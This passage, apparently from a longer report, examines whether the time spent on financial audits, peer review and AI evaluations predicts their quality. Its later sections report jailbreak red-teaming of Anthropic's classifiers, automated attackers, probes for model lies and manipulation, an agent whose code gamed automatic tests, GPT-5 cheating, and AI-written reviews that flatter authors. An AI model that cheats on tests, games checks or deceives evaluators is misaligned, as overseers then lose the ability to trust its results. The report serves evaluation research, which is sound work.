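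Audit firms can't always make up for a shorter window by sending more people, because some work can't be divided that way. Lambert and colleagues surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said it was hard to get and assess complicated valuations in time, such as those of pensions and goodwill, and to settle corrections with the client. If a pension specialist needs three weeks to produce a figure, ten more auditors can't check it any sooner. The investigators at OpenAI had a similar problem when the company needed extra time to assemble the data they had asked for.

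A long audit isn't necessarily a careful one either. Audit Analytics' *Are Lengthy Audit Report Lags a Warning Signal?* describes research finding that companies whose audits took unusually long were more likely to restate their accounts later. The researchers attribute this to time pressure, since an audit that drags on may end in a rush to meet the deadline.

### Who does the work, and when

More recent South Korean disclosures include the dates of the auditors' fieldwork and the hours worked at each rank. For Samsung Electronics' 2014 accounts, PwC reported 43,411 hours by 110 people, 59 of them senior auditors or managers. Heo and colleagues used these disclosures to study what happens when an audit firm has too many clients at once.

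Nearly all South Korean companies end their financial year in December, so their auditors are busiest soon afterwards. In the sample, auditors were doing fieldwork at one company on 2 January 2015 and at 425 on 11 February. Heo and colleagues counted a date as busy for an audit firm if the firm was working at more than a fifth of its clients, and classed an audit as a busy-season audit if at least 70 per cent of its fieldwork fell on such dates.

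Busy-season audits had larger abnormal accruals and more misstatements. Senior auditors, who had at least three years' experience, spent fewer hours on them, while the hours of partners and junior staff stayed about the same. Quality declined less when senior and junior auditors did a larger share of the year-end work, but a larger share for partners did not help. Partners usually join near the end of an audit, when it may be too late to gather missing evidence.

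The busy season also did less damage when auditors had done more of the work before the end of the financial year, although audit firms hadn't generally moved work forward. In *Does continuous auditing enhance the quality of financial reporting?*, Lee, Kang and colleagues likewise found lower abnormal accruals where South Korean auditors had worked more hours in the first three quarters of the year. These findings give some support for embedding AI evaluators with a developer well before a release.

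Crowded deadlines seem to matter outside South Korea's busy season too. *Client Deadline Concentration in Audit Offices and Audit Quality* finds that audits are worse when an audit office's clients have deadlines close together. If three AI developers release models in the same month, an outside evaluator might have reasonable time for each but too few experienced people for all three. Someone reading one of the reports might not learn about the other two evaluations.

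### What AI audits lack

This research would be difficult to repeat on AI audits, even if every evaluator published its hours. Financial auditors follow shared standards. South Korean firms use the International Standards on Auditing, and the four largest also apply their networks' global methods, so an hour of work on one company's accounts is roughly comparable to an hour on another's. AI evaluators have no equally settled procedure, so one might spend an hour interviewing engineers and another might spend it writing an attack.

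Researchers also need many similar clients to work out how long an audit should take. Cho and colleagues had more than 12,000 audits. Azzali and colleagues had 700 and still struggled to show that the value of an extra hour had changed. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and outsiders rarely learn how many hours anyone spent testing them, so an estimate of normal hours would be little more than a guess. The models and the tests also change quickly, and the Italian results suggest that a relationship between hours and quality may not hold when auditors have to check different things.

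The most serious gap is that AI audits have no equivalent of a restatement. A company that finds a material error in its accounts has to correct them publicly, and its auditors return to the same business the following year. This gives researchers an incomplete record of what earlier audits missed. An AI developer may replace a model before anyone discovers what its evaluators missed, and a harmful answer in a private conversation may never become known. The Belfer Center found that companies seldom publicly document how they responded to serious problems that evaluators reported. There is probably even less of a record of the problems that evaluators missed.

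## Do peer reviewers who spend longer write better reviews?

Reviewers for one medical journal wrote better reviews when they spent longer on them, but only up to about three hours. Researchers can also put errors into a paper, send it to reviewers and see which ones they miss, which is hard to do with real company accounts. In two such studies, the typical reviewer found only a quarter to a third of the errors.

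In academic peer review, a journal or conference asks a few experts, called referees, to read a paper, point out its problems and recommend whether to publish it. Most work alone and unpaid, in whatever hours they can spare.

### Hours of work and weeks of waiting

In *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey on the cost of peer review, researchers reported spending a median of four hours on a first review and two hours on a revised version. The middle half of the answers for a first review ranged from three to six hours. In another survey, of chemists at American universities, about 30 per cent said they spent two hours or less on each review. These times are self-reported, and some respondents may have rounded up to seem conscientious.

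Publons' *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), a report by a company that tracks reviewers' work, gives a median of five hours spent on each review. The median time between agreeing to do a review and sending it in was 16.4 days, so five hours is about 5 per cent of the normal working hours in that period. Editors can see from their records when a review arrived, but they usually have to ask the reviewer how much work went into it.

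### Little gain after three hours

In *What makes a good reviewer and a good review for a general medical journal?* (1998), Black, van Rooyen and colleagues found that reviews scored higher the longer reviewers had spent on them, up to three hours but not beyond. They studied 690 reviews of papers submitted to the BMJ, a British medical journal. Two editors scored each review, and for 507 of the reviews the paper's author did too. They used a questionnaire about matters such as how well the reviewer discussed the paper's methods and backed up criticisms.

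The study is evidence against treating long hours as reassurance, since reviews that took six hours were on average no better than those that took three. It doesn't show that reviewers should stop after three hours, because they chose how long to spend, and those who took six may have had harder papers or known less about the subject. If so, the extra time could have helped them reach the same standard as colleagues who needed only three.

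The reviewers' backgrounds explained just 8 per cent of the variation in quality. Training in epidemiology or statistics was the only characteristic associated with higher scores from both editors and authors.

The number of days a reviewer takes can be a misleading sign of care. In an early analysis from the same research group, reported in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), North American reviewers scored higher than others and took six days longer on average to return their reviews. The researchers called the delay inevitable, presumably because papers and reviews had to cross the Atlantic by post.

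### Shorter deadlines

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, tested ways to get reviews sooner. They randomly divided about 1,500 referees for the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. One group had six weeks to report and another had four. A third had four weeks and a $100 reward for meeting the deadline. The fourth had six weeks, and the researchers told them that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

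Cutting the deadline from six weeks to four reduced the median wait from 48 days to 36, and the payment cut it by about eight more days. Publishing referees' times saved only two and a half days. The quality of the reports hardly changed. Chetty and colleagues could have missed a small decline, because they had to judge quality by indirect signs, such as whether the editor followed the referee's recommendation, and an editor may follow a bad one.

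*It takes a researcher 3-5 hours to review a manuscript* (2021), an article about the experiment, is named after an editors' joke that a review takes this long whether the deadline is a week or six months. It reports that nearly half of the referees in the cash group submitted their reports between the reminder email and the deadline. If they did most of the reading in those last few days, a shorter deadline mainly cut the time the paper sat in an inbox.

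The journal *Biology Open* signed up reviewers in advance and paid them £220 per paper if they met the deadline and the editor found the review good enough. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that the average review time fell from more than seven weeks to just over five working days. *Fast & Fair peer review* reports that 20 papers in the first trial received reviews and a decision in an average of 4.6 working days, and that editors judged that quality had not dropped.

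The evidence on quality from that trial is weak. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) reports that editors could give a review 0, 50 or 100 points, and that every review received 100. The reviews may all have been excellent, but identical scores can't show whether fast reviews were slightly worse than slow ones. The journal also included all the papers handled by two of its ten editors, rather than assigning papers to the scheme at random.

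Payment alone probably doesn't explain most of the time saved. Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers* summarises a trial in which another journal, *Critical Care Medicine*, offered $250 to half of 715 invited reviewers. The paid reviews arrived only one day sooner on average. Besides paying its freelance reviewers, *Biology Open* gave them one working day to accept or decline and four to finish, and these deadlines may have mattered more than the fee.

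Even four working days contain 32 working hours, eight times what the median reviewer says a first review takes. The same cut could do much more damage to an AI evaluation that fills its testing window. Suppose three evaluators have five working days, or 120 person-hours, for tests that need 110. If the company takes away one day, they have 96 hours and must leave out some of the testing. When the US shortened its deadlines for company accounts, quality likewise seems to have fallen only where auditors lost time. A short window is therefore a warning sign only if the work needs more hours than the team has.

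### The errors reviewers missed

In the late 1990s, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. They tested whether reviewers did better if they had to sign their reports or didn't know who had written the paper. Neither made a clear difference. According to the Peer Review Congress abstract, 221 people sent in reports, and the median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, with nobody commenting on more than five.

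A larger experiment at the BMJ tested whether training would help. The researchers prepared three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, and sent all three to every reviewer over several months. Some reviewers received training after the first paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

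A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine major errors is about 29 per cent thorough. Two such reviewers working independently would together find half of the errors at most, and probably fewer, because both would tend to notice the errors that are easier to see. Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, in which the way a trial assigns patients to treatments favours one side. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

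The training consisted of either a one-day workshop or a package for reviewers to study at home. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, found that it helped for a while without making reviews longer:

| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, out of nine | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper, out of nine | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

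On the second paper, the home-study group found 47 per cent more major errors than the untrained group, although the groups didn't differ significantly in the time they spent. By the third paper, about six months later, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) gives average times of 117 minutes with training and 109 without, apparently for that third paper.

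All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, yet the untrained reviewers found more errors in it than in the second. They may have learned from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to spot. Some of the weaker reviewers had also dropped out. Those who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

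These results don't show that extra time is useless. The researchers didn't assign anyone to work for longer, and reviewers averaged under two hours, well below the three hours at which Black and colleagues saw quality level off. Another hour might have turned up more errors, but it probably wouldn't have helped a reviewer who didn't know how to check whether a trial had assigned its patients fairly.

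The training results also raise a doubt about the three-hour finding. Home study led reviewers to find nearly 50% more major errors, but the editors' quality scores rose only from 2.56 to 2.85 on a five-point scale, a gain the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter to a journal. Black and colleagues used an earlier version of the same questionnaire, so reviewers who worked for more than three hours could have found more errors without earning noticeably higher scores.

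Error counts can understate a review's quality, because a reviewer may stop before listing everything. In a letter to Times Higher Education, someone who had unknowingly reviewed a BMJ test paper recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. By the researchers' count, this reviewer missed most of the errors. But the review was adequate for deciding whether to publish, and spending more time on the paper would not have changed the decision.

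That can't explain all the missed errors, because many reviewers didn't realise the paper was unpublishable. Even among those who reviewed more than one of the BMJ papers, 30 per cent did not recommend rejecting the first.

Choosing a reviewer with the right expertise seems to help more than general training. Bruce and colleagues combined two randomised trials, covering 105 papers at a Spanish medical journal, in which some papers got an additional reviewer who specialised in statistics. They estimated that the average paper with this extra review ended up better than about 72 per cent of papers without it, with a plausible range of 58 to 84 per cent. Giving reviewers a checklist had no clear effect, as in the experiments with software inspectors. An extra reviewer also adds hours, so part of the benefit may come from having another person read the paper.

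### Are longer reviews more thorough?

The length of a review, like the time spent on it, is a measure of effort, and editors and outsiders can check length more easily. Abdelghani Maddi argued in 2024 that longer reviews improve papers. In *On the peer review reports*, he and a colleague had compared the length of reviews with later citations for 57,482 published papers. Greater length was associated with more citations only above about 947 words.

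The average review in Publons' records is 477 words, so by this standard most reviews would be too short to make a difference. But citations are a poor measure of whether a reviewer caught the errors. A popular subject may lead researchers to cite a paper more and reviewers to write more about it. The study also covers only published papers, so it leaves out cases where a reviewer found a fatal flaw and the journal rejected the paper.

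Maddi also warns that asking for a review within a week could lower its quality. His figures can't show this, because they count words instead of measuring time.

The journal may also partly explain why papers with longer reviews get more citations. *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness of peer reviews* (Severin, Strinzel and colleagues, 2023) covers 10,000 reviews for medical and life science journals. It groups the journals into ten levels of impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive in a year. The median review had 185 words in the lowest group and 387 in the highest. Papers in high-impact journals get more citations by definition, so long reviews and frequent citations would tend to go together even if the reviews had no effect on the papers.

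Severin and colleagues also looked at what reviewers wrote about. In the lowest group, 40 per cent of sentences dealt with a study's materials and methods, compared with 52 per cent in the highest. They regard this as a sign of thoroughness, which is reasonable, since many of the errors that matter most are in the methods. But they classified sentences by topic and didn't check whether the comments were correct, and a reviewer could write ten sentences about the methods and still miss the biased randomisation.

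The averages are also a poor guide to any one review. A quarter of the reviews in the lowest group had 359 words or more, while a quarter of those in the highest had 213 or fewer. Severin and colleagues conclude that a journal's impact factor is a bad predictor of how well its reviewers examined a particular paper. Similarly, the name of a well-known AI evaluator may be weak evidence that a particular audit was thorough.

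Publons found that journals with higher impact factors received longer reviews sooner. Someone who distrusted fast reviews would therefore prefer the low-impact journals, whose reviews were shorter. Reviews from countries with long-established research systems averaged 528 words, compared with 250 for those from countries with emerging ones. Publons suggests that some reviewers may be less comfortable writing in English, and it calls length an "admittedly weak" indicator of quality.

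### Reviews written by AI

A chatbot can now write a long review in less time than a person needs to read the paper. The scale of AI-written reviews became clear in November 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* reports that ICLR reviewers had an average of five papers each and two weeks to review them. At four hours a paper, that is 20 hours of work on top of their jobs.

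Graham Neubig, an AI researcher, suspected that chatbots had written some of the reviews he saw. They were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and asked for unusual analyses, according to Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). He offered a reward to anyone who could scan all the reviews for AI-written text, and Pangram, which makes detection software, did so. Pangram classed 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21 per cent) as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

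False alarms are unlikely to explain the result, although Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI-written text. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, cites internal and external audits in which the software wrongly flagged less than 0.1 per cent of human writing. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged at most about 76 of the ICLR reviews. Pangram also ran the software on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated.

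The software can't detect how long a reviewer spent on the paper. One reviewer might study it for four hours and have a chatbot turn rough notes into prose, while another might upload the paper to a chatbot and paste in the answer without reading either. Both could submit reviews of the same length on the last day of the two weeks.

The fully AI-generated reviews were also significantly longer than human-written ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). An editor who trusts long reviews will therefore tend to favour AI-written ones. Suppose half of the AI-generated reviews exceed some length, compared with a quarter of the rest. AI would then have written about 35 per cent of the long reviews, although it wrote 21 per cent of all reviews.

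AI-generated reviews also gave papers slightly higher scores, averaging 4.4 compared with 4.1 for human reviews. Pangram attributes this to chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although the AI and human reviews may also have covered different papers. A good model might notice statistical mistakes that most of the BMJ's reviewers missed, so an AI-written review isn't necessarily worse at finding errors. But an editor would have to check its comments against the paper to know how well it did.

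The same problem affects AI audits. A company could publish as much AI-written analysis as the investigators at OpenAI had to deal with, without anyone having read all of it.

ICLR has since added a check for AI-written reviews. It already flagged very short reviews as possibly low in quality to area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing. According to its retrospective on the 2026 conference, it also ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that reviewers who used AI carelessly also risked having their own papers rejected. A check on length alone might have flagged the BMJ reviewer whose review only listed three fatal flaws, but it would have passed a long AI-written review from someone who had never opened the paper.

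## Does more testing time reveal more about an AI system?

Extra testing time can greatly change a result if testers use it to fix whatever is limiting the model's performance. In September 2024, METR tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. At first it did much worse than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. After METR spent four days improving the supporting software, o1-preview performed as well as the best publicly available model.

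An AI agent needs software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results and gives it a record of what it has tried. If that software suits a different kind of model, the agent can fail at tasks it is able to do. Building this software is part of what evaluators call elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Elicitation also includes writing prompts and choosing tools.

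Without those four days, METR would have underestimated the model, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when a company is deciding whether to release it. But the time helped because of how METR used it. A team that already had suitable software might have reached the same result on the first morning, while repeating the original test for four days would only have produced a more precise underestimate. The result also doesn't show that four days was enough, since a fifth might have raised the score again.

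### Letting the model work for longer

Testers can also get more out of a model by giving it more compute, usually as more tokens in each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests that allowed models up to 50 million tokens on each hacking task. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Böhme and Falk found similar diminishing returns when they used more machines to look for software bugs.

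The extra tokens weren't very expensive. An attempt cost about $10 on average. At that rate, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in a later AISI study would cost about $3,550.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the most advanced models from about two hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the hardest ones first. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours with a budget below 30 million tokens. A team that kept the low cap could have tested for another month and still concluded that these models couldn't do a full day's hacking.

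The effect varies a great deal between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the usual token budgets on five public benchmarks with larger ones. They report these average gains for six models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
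| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Increasing the budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect on HealthBench, while ten times the usual budget added about 12 points on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

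AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running its code. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of 15.5 points when they told models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. Hackers get this feedback automatically because a break-in either works or doesn't, so a large token budget is probably more realistic in hacking tests than in tests of medical advice.

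These scores also give a model credit if any of its answers is correct. Counting only its first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the benchmarks. Someone who couldn't tell which answer was right would therefore get less from the model than these scores suggest.

A model that runs out of tokens may not benefit from a larger budget. In one set of hacking tasks described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model hit its token limit in about 81 per cent of its failures, but its success rate stayed almost flat as the simulated budget grew. It may have been using its tokens unproductively. When the tested models could solve a task, they nearly always did so within 2.5 million tokens, and allowing 5 million made almost no difference.

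More tokens also reveal little if the test is too easy. UK AISI reports that even with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens, two models from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its hacking suite. Testers would need harder tasks to learn more about these models.

The time needed to use a large token budget depends mainly on how many tokens testers can send and receive per minute. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, that would take just over six days. At 400 million a minute, the highest limit OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators, it could take 44 minutes, though possibly longer because each attempt has to run step by step. In this case, raising the limit could help testers more than adding a week to their testing window.

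### Red-team hours and what they found

When red-teamers fail to break a system, readers have to decide how much reassurance to take from the hours spent trying. A well-documented example is Anthropic's testing of Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. They offered participants up to $15,000 to get answers to ten forbidden questions.

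Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak in "over 3,000" hours of red teaming over two months. That figure is the cautious end of an estimate from usage logs. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This works out to about 16 hours per person by the cautious figure, or 26 by the average estimate.

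The result also depends on what counts as success. A universal jailbreak had to get the protected model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers close to full detail on more than six questions.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public jailbreak challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part, exchanging more than 300,000 messages with the model over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

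Finding one universal jailbreak in the second trial is compatible with finding none in the first. By the 3/t rule, 3,000 hours without a find can't rule out a rate of one per 1,000 hours, which would produce an average of 3.7 finds in the next 3,700 hours. Even if the first trial really lasted 4,720 hours, the rule would allow an average of about 2.4. If the true rate was one per 6,700 hours, the total for both trials, there was a 64 per cent chance that the first 3,000 hours would turn up nothing.

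The comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants and questions. Anthropic also trained new classifiers after the first trial that blocked far fewer harmless requests, and the public trial probably used a version of these.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the earlier design and tested three successors. They counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions.

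| Version | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter for questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | none with close to full detail |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours red teaming the final version and made one high-risk find. This is the lowest rate in the table, but one find is weak evidence that the final version is harder to break. If it had been exactly as easy to break as the two-stage filter, testers would have expected about 1.7 finds in 198,000 attempts, with a 48 per cent chance of one or none. At the earlier design's rate, the chance of one or none would still have been about 12 per cent.

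Based on hours alone, the test of the final version sets a weaker limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks than the original trial did. Finding none in 1,736 hours can't rule out a rate of one in about 580 hours, compared with one in 1,000 after the first 3,000. The final version may well be stronger, but the number of hours isn't enough to establish that.

Tests of the two-stage filter show how much results can depend on who is testing. Participants in the reward scheme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak that gave close to full detail. Experts working outside the scheme did find universal jailbreaks, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

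### What the time to a first success measures

Red-teamers sometimes report how long they took to break a system, but that time may not reliably measure the strength of its defence. The four universal jailbreaks against the earlier design took an average of 27 hours, according to the people who found them. The only one against its first successor took 100 hours. The filters may well explain some of that difference, but so may differences between the people who happened to succeed.

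These averages also exclude testers who failed. The one high-risk finding against the final version took 30 hours, but the whole group spent 1,736 hours to produce it. A similar test would probably need closer to 1,736 hours than to 30.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest high-risk find took longer on the final version than on any other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the earlier design had 13 finds, any of which could have been quick. If finds took 30 hours on average for both versions and followed the exponential pattern, the quickest of 13 would average only about 2.3 hours.

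If a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, averaging only the survival times of those who died would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis avoids this by including how long researchers observed the other patients. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to red teaming. Its automated attacker tries up to ten strategies for getting an AI agent to carry out a harmful task and stops at the first success. "Time" here means the number of strategies tried, which is closer to a compute budget than to hours.

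The score adds up the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. Suppose the attacker can eventually misuse each of two agents on 60 per cent of tasks. The first agent scores 10 × 0.6 = 6 if every success against it comes with the first strategy, while the second scores only 0.6 if every success comes with the tenth. An ordinary success rate would treat them as equally safe, even though someone who gave up after nine strategies would never succeed against the second agent.

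The result still depends heavily on the attacker, and in one experiment changing the attacker made much more difference than doubling the number of tries. Talokar and colleagues also measured how fully the agents carried out the harmful tasks. An agent built on Qwen3-Next, an openly available model, averaged 67.8 out of 100 against five of the team's own strategies and 27.0 against five from X-Teaming, an older attack program designed for chatbots. Doubling the number of the team's strategies to ten raised the average only to 72.7.

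They use survival analysis to separate some of these influences. For instance, they estimate the chance that the next strategy will work if all the previous ones have failed, and compare that chance between languages for the same harmful task. Comparing human red-teamers in the same way would require several of them to attack the same system, because one expert's time on one system can't show whether the system was strong or the expert was slow.

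Test results also depend on how much computing power the tested model has for reasoning. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that on many tasks attacks succeeded less often when the model had more of it. If a developer later reduced that power to save money, an attack that had taken a red team ten hours might take much less time.

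### Why a million attempts may not be a million ideas

An automated attacker can make more attempts overnight than a person could in a year, but many of them may be alike. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another and rewarded it only for success. The attacker wrote 110,592 attacks over three training runs. To measure their variety, Tava used software that converts similar texts into similar lists of numbers.

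By the end of training, the attacks on a given topic had lost 37 to 39 per cent of their variety, and the attacker's first try worked on 58 to 85 per cent of the test topics, up from 4 per cent or less.

Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven broad styles. One style's share rose from 14 per cent early in training to 63 per cent near the end. Two others together made up about 0.1 per cent of the last 5,616 successes, or around six attacks. A report that gave only the number of successes would make the search look much broader than it was.

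Some of the apparent narrowing arose because the attacks grew longer during training, and the software tends to rate longer texts as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, variety fell by 28 to 32 per cent, though this estimate is less certain. Tava also decided to end training early after checks had shown the drop, which could exaggerate the result. The experiment covered only one pair of fairly small models, and in two of the three runs variety increased before it fell.

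Still, the finding is a good reason to be careful with counts of attempts. An attacker that has settled on one style of attack is unlikely to find a fault that only another style would expose. Another week of training could add a million attempts and make that fault harder to find.

Repeated attempts also make it hard to compare systems by finds per attempt. If one red team sends ten near-copies of each attack and another sends each attack once, the system the first team tested will look ten times as secure. Participants in the test of Anthropic's final version averaged 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds, so many attempts were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones.

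### Trading access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues, who criticised the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, also tested which resources help auditors most. They varied access, which is how much of the model's inner workings an auditor can see; data, which is the number of queries or transcripts available; and compute, which is the size of the probe, a small neural network that the auditor trains to make the judgment.

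At the lowest level of access, auditors saw only the model's answer. The next level added numbers showing how confident the model was in that answer. Further levels added the hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between question and answer), starting with those nearest the answer. Goyal and colleagues trained probes 64 times for each combination of resources. They then looked for combinations that worked equally well, which show when an auditor can use more of one resource to make up for having less of another.

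| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's question | How different are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response or its response to another input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 large language models |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
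| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

The fairness audit needed little access because it only compared two average predictions, which can be calculated from the model's outputs. With reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A company could therefore keep its model's internals private and still allow a good fairness audit, as long as it let the auditor make enough queries.

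The results for detecting manipulation were very different. Goyal and colleagues measured how often a probe would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the answers stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute they had. Seeing the confidence figure raised the score by 0.08 on average, seeing the hidden layer nearest the answer added another 0.06, and seeing the one nearest the question added another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries made little difference.

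For lies, they used the same kind of score, and data could replace some of the missing access:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as many transcripts didn't quite make up for not having access to one hidden layer, but for Mistral, one of the four models, more data could make up for it. Access to deeper layers added very little for the other three models.

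Goyal and colleagues did not vary time, but they suggest that future experiments could include the length of an audit. Their results still give some idea of the effect more time might have, because auditors with more time can often collect more data. If an auditor without access to hidden layers can collect 100 transcripts a day, a month of work would raise their score for detecting lies from about 0.73 to 0.90. At the same rate, an auditor with access to one hidden layer would reach 0.92 on the first day. An auditor looking for manipulation with access only to the answers would still do no better than guessing after a year.

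Auditors can also use extra time to come up with better methods, as METR did with o1-preview. An experiment that compares a fixed set of probe designs would miss most of that benefit. Charnock and colleagues expect longer evaluations to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers.

More data of the same kind can do harm. The lie-detecting probes were trained on transcripts in which the model had been instructed to deceive. With the most data and full access, they scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but averaged only 0.67 on kinds not in their training data. Training on more than about 560 transcripts usually made probes that used hidden layers worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lie, while they kept improving on the familiar kind. An auditor could spend three more weeks collecting transcripts, see the test score rise, and become less likely to catch the model lying in real use.

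The exact trade-offs probably won't carry over to audits of the most advanced models, because two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers, and in all three the researchers already knew the right answers. But the explanation for the contrast between fairness and manipulation should apply more widely. Further queries help only if the model's answers contain the information the auditor needs.

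### What human hours still measure

When AI agents do most of the testing and reading, if evaluators record human hours separately, those hours can still show how much effort people put into designing the tests and checking the agents' reports.

Some human checking is hard to replace. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI agent attempted a small set of real software tasks. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. Running the tests another thousand times would have made the agent look reliably good. The problem became clear only because someone spent time reading the code.

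AI review can also find problems that people would struggle to find by hand. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and the answers made METR more confident in the results. Writing the questions and judging the answers probably took little time compared with the testing, but more machine time couldn't have replaced this work.

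People also need to spend time finding out what an AI reviewer missed. Suppose the AI reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 400 as suspicious. A person who spends five minutes on each flagged transcript will work for about 33 hours and learn how many of the flags were correct, but nothing about the other 9,600 transcripts. If the person then spends 25 hours on 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and finds no problems, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1 per cent, or 96 transcripts, on the share with problems. A report that mentioned only "58 hours of human review" wouldn't show whether anyone had read the unflagged transcripts.

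## When is a review too fast to have been real?

If the recorded review time is shorter than anyone would need to read the material, the reviewer didn't read all of it. This is the best reason to treat speed as a warning, because it doesn't depend on how long other reviews took. But it only disproves a claim that the reviewer read everything, and there are several honest ways to finish a review quickly without reading everything.

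### Reading speed as a floor

Suppose an auditor signs a statement that she has read 100 transcripts of about 1,000 words each. The computer's log shows that she signed it an hour after opening the first transcript.

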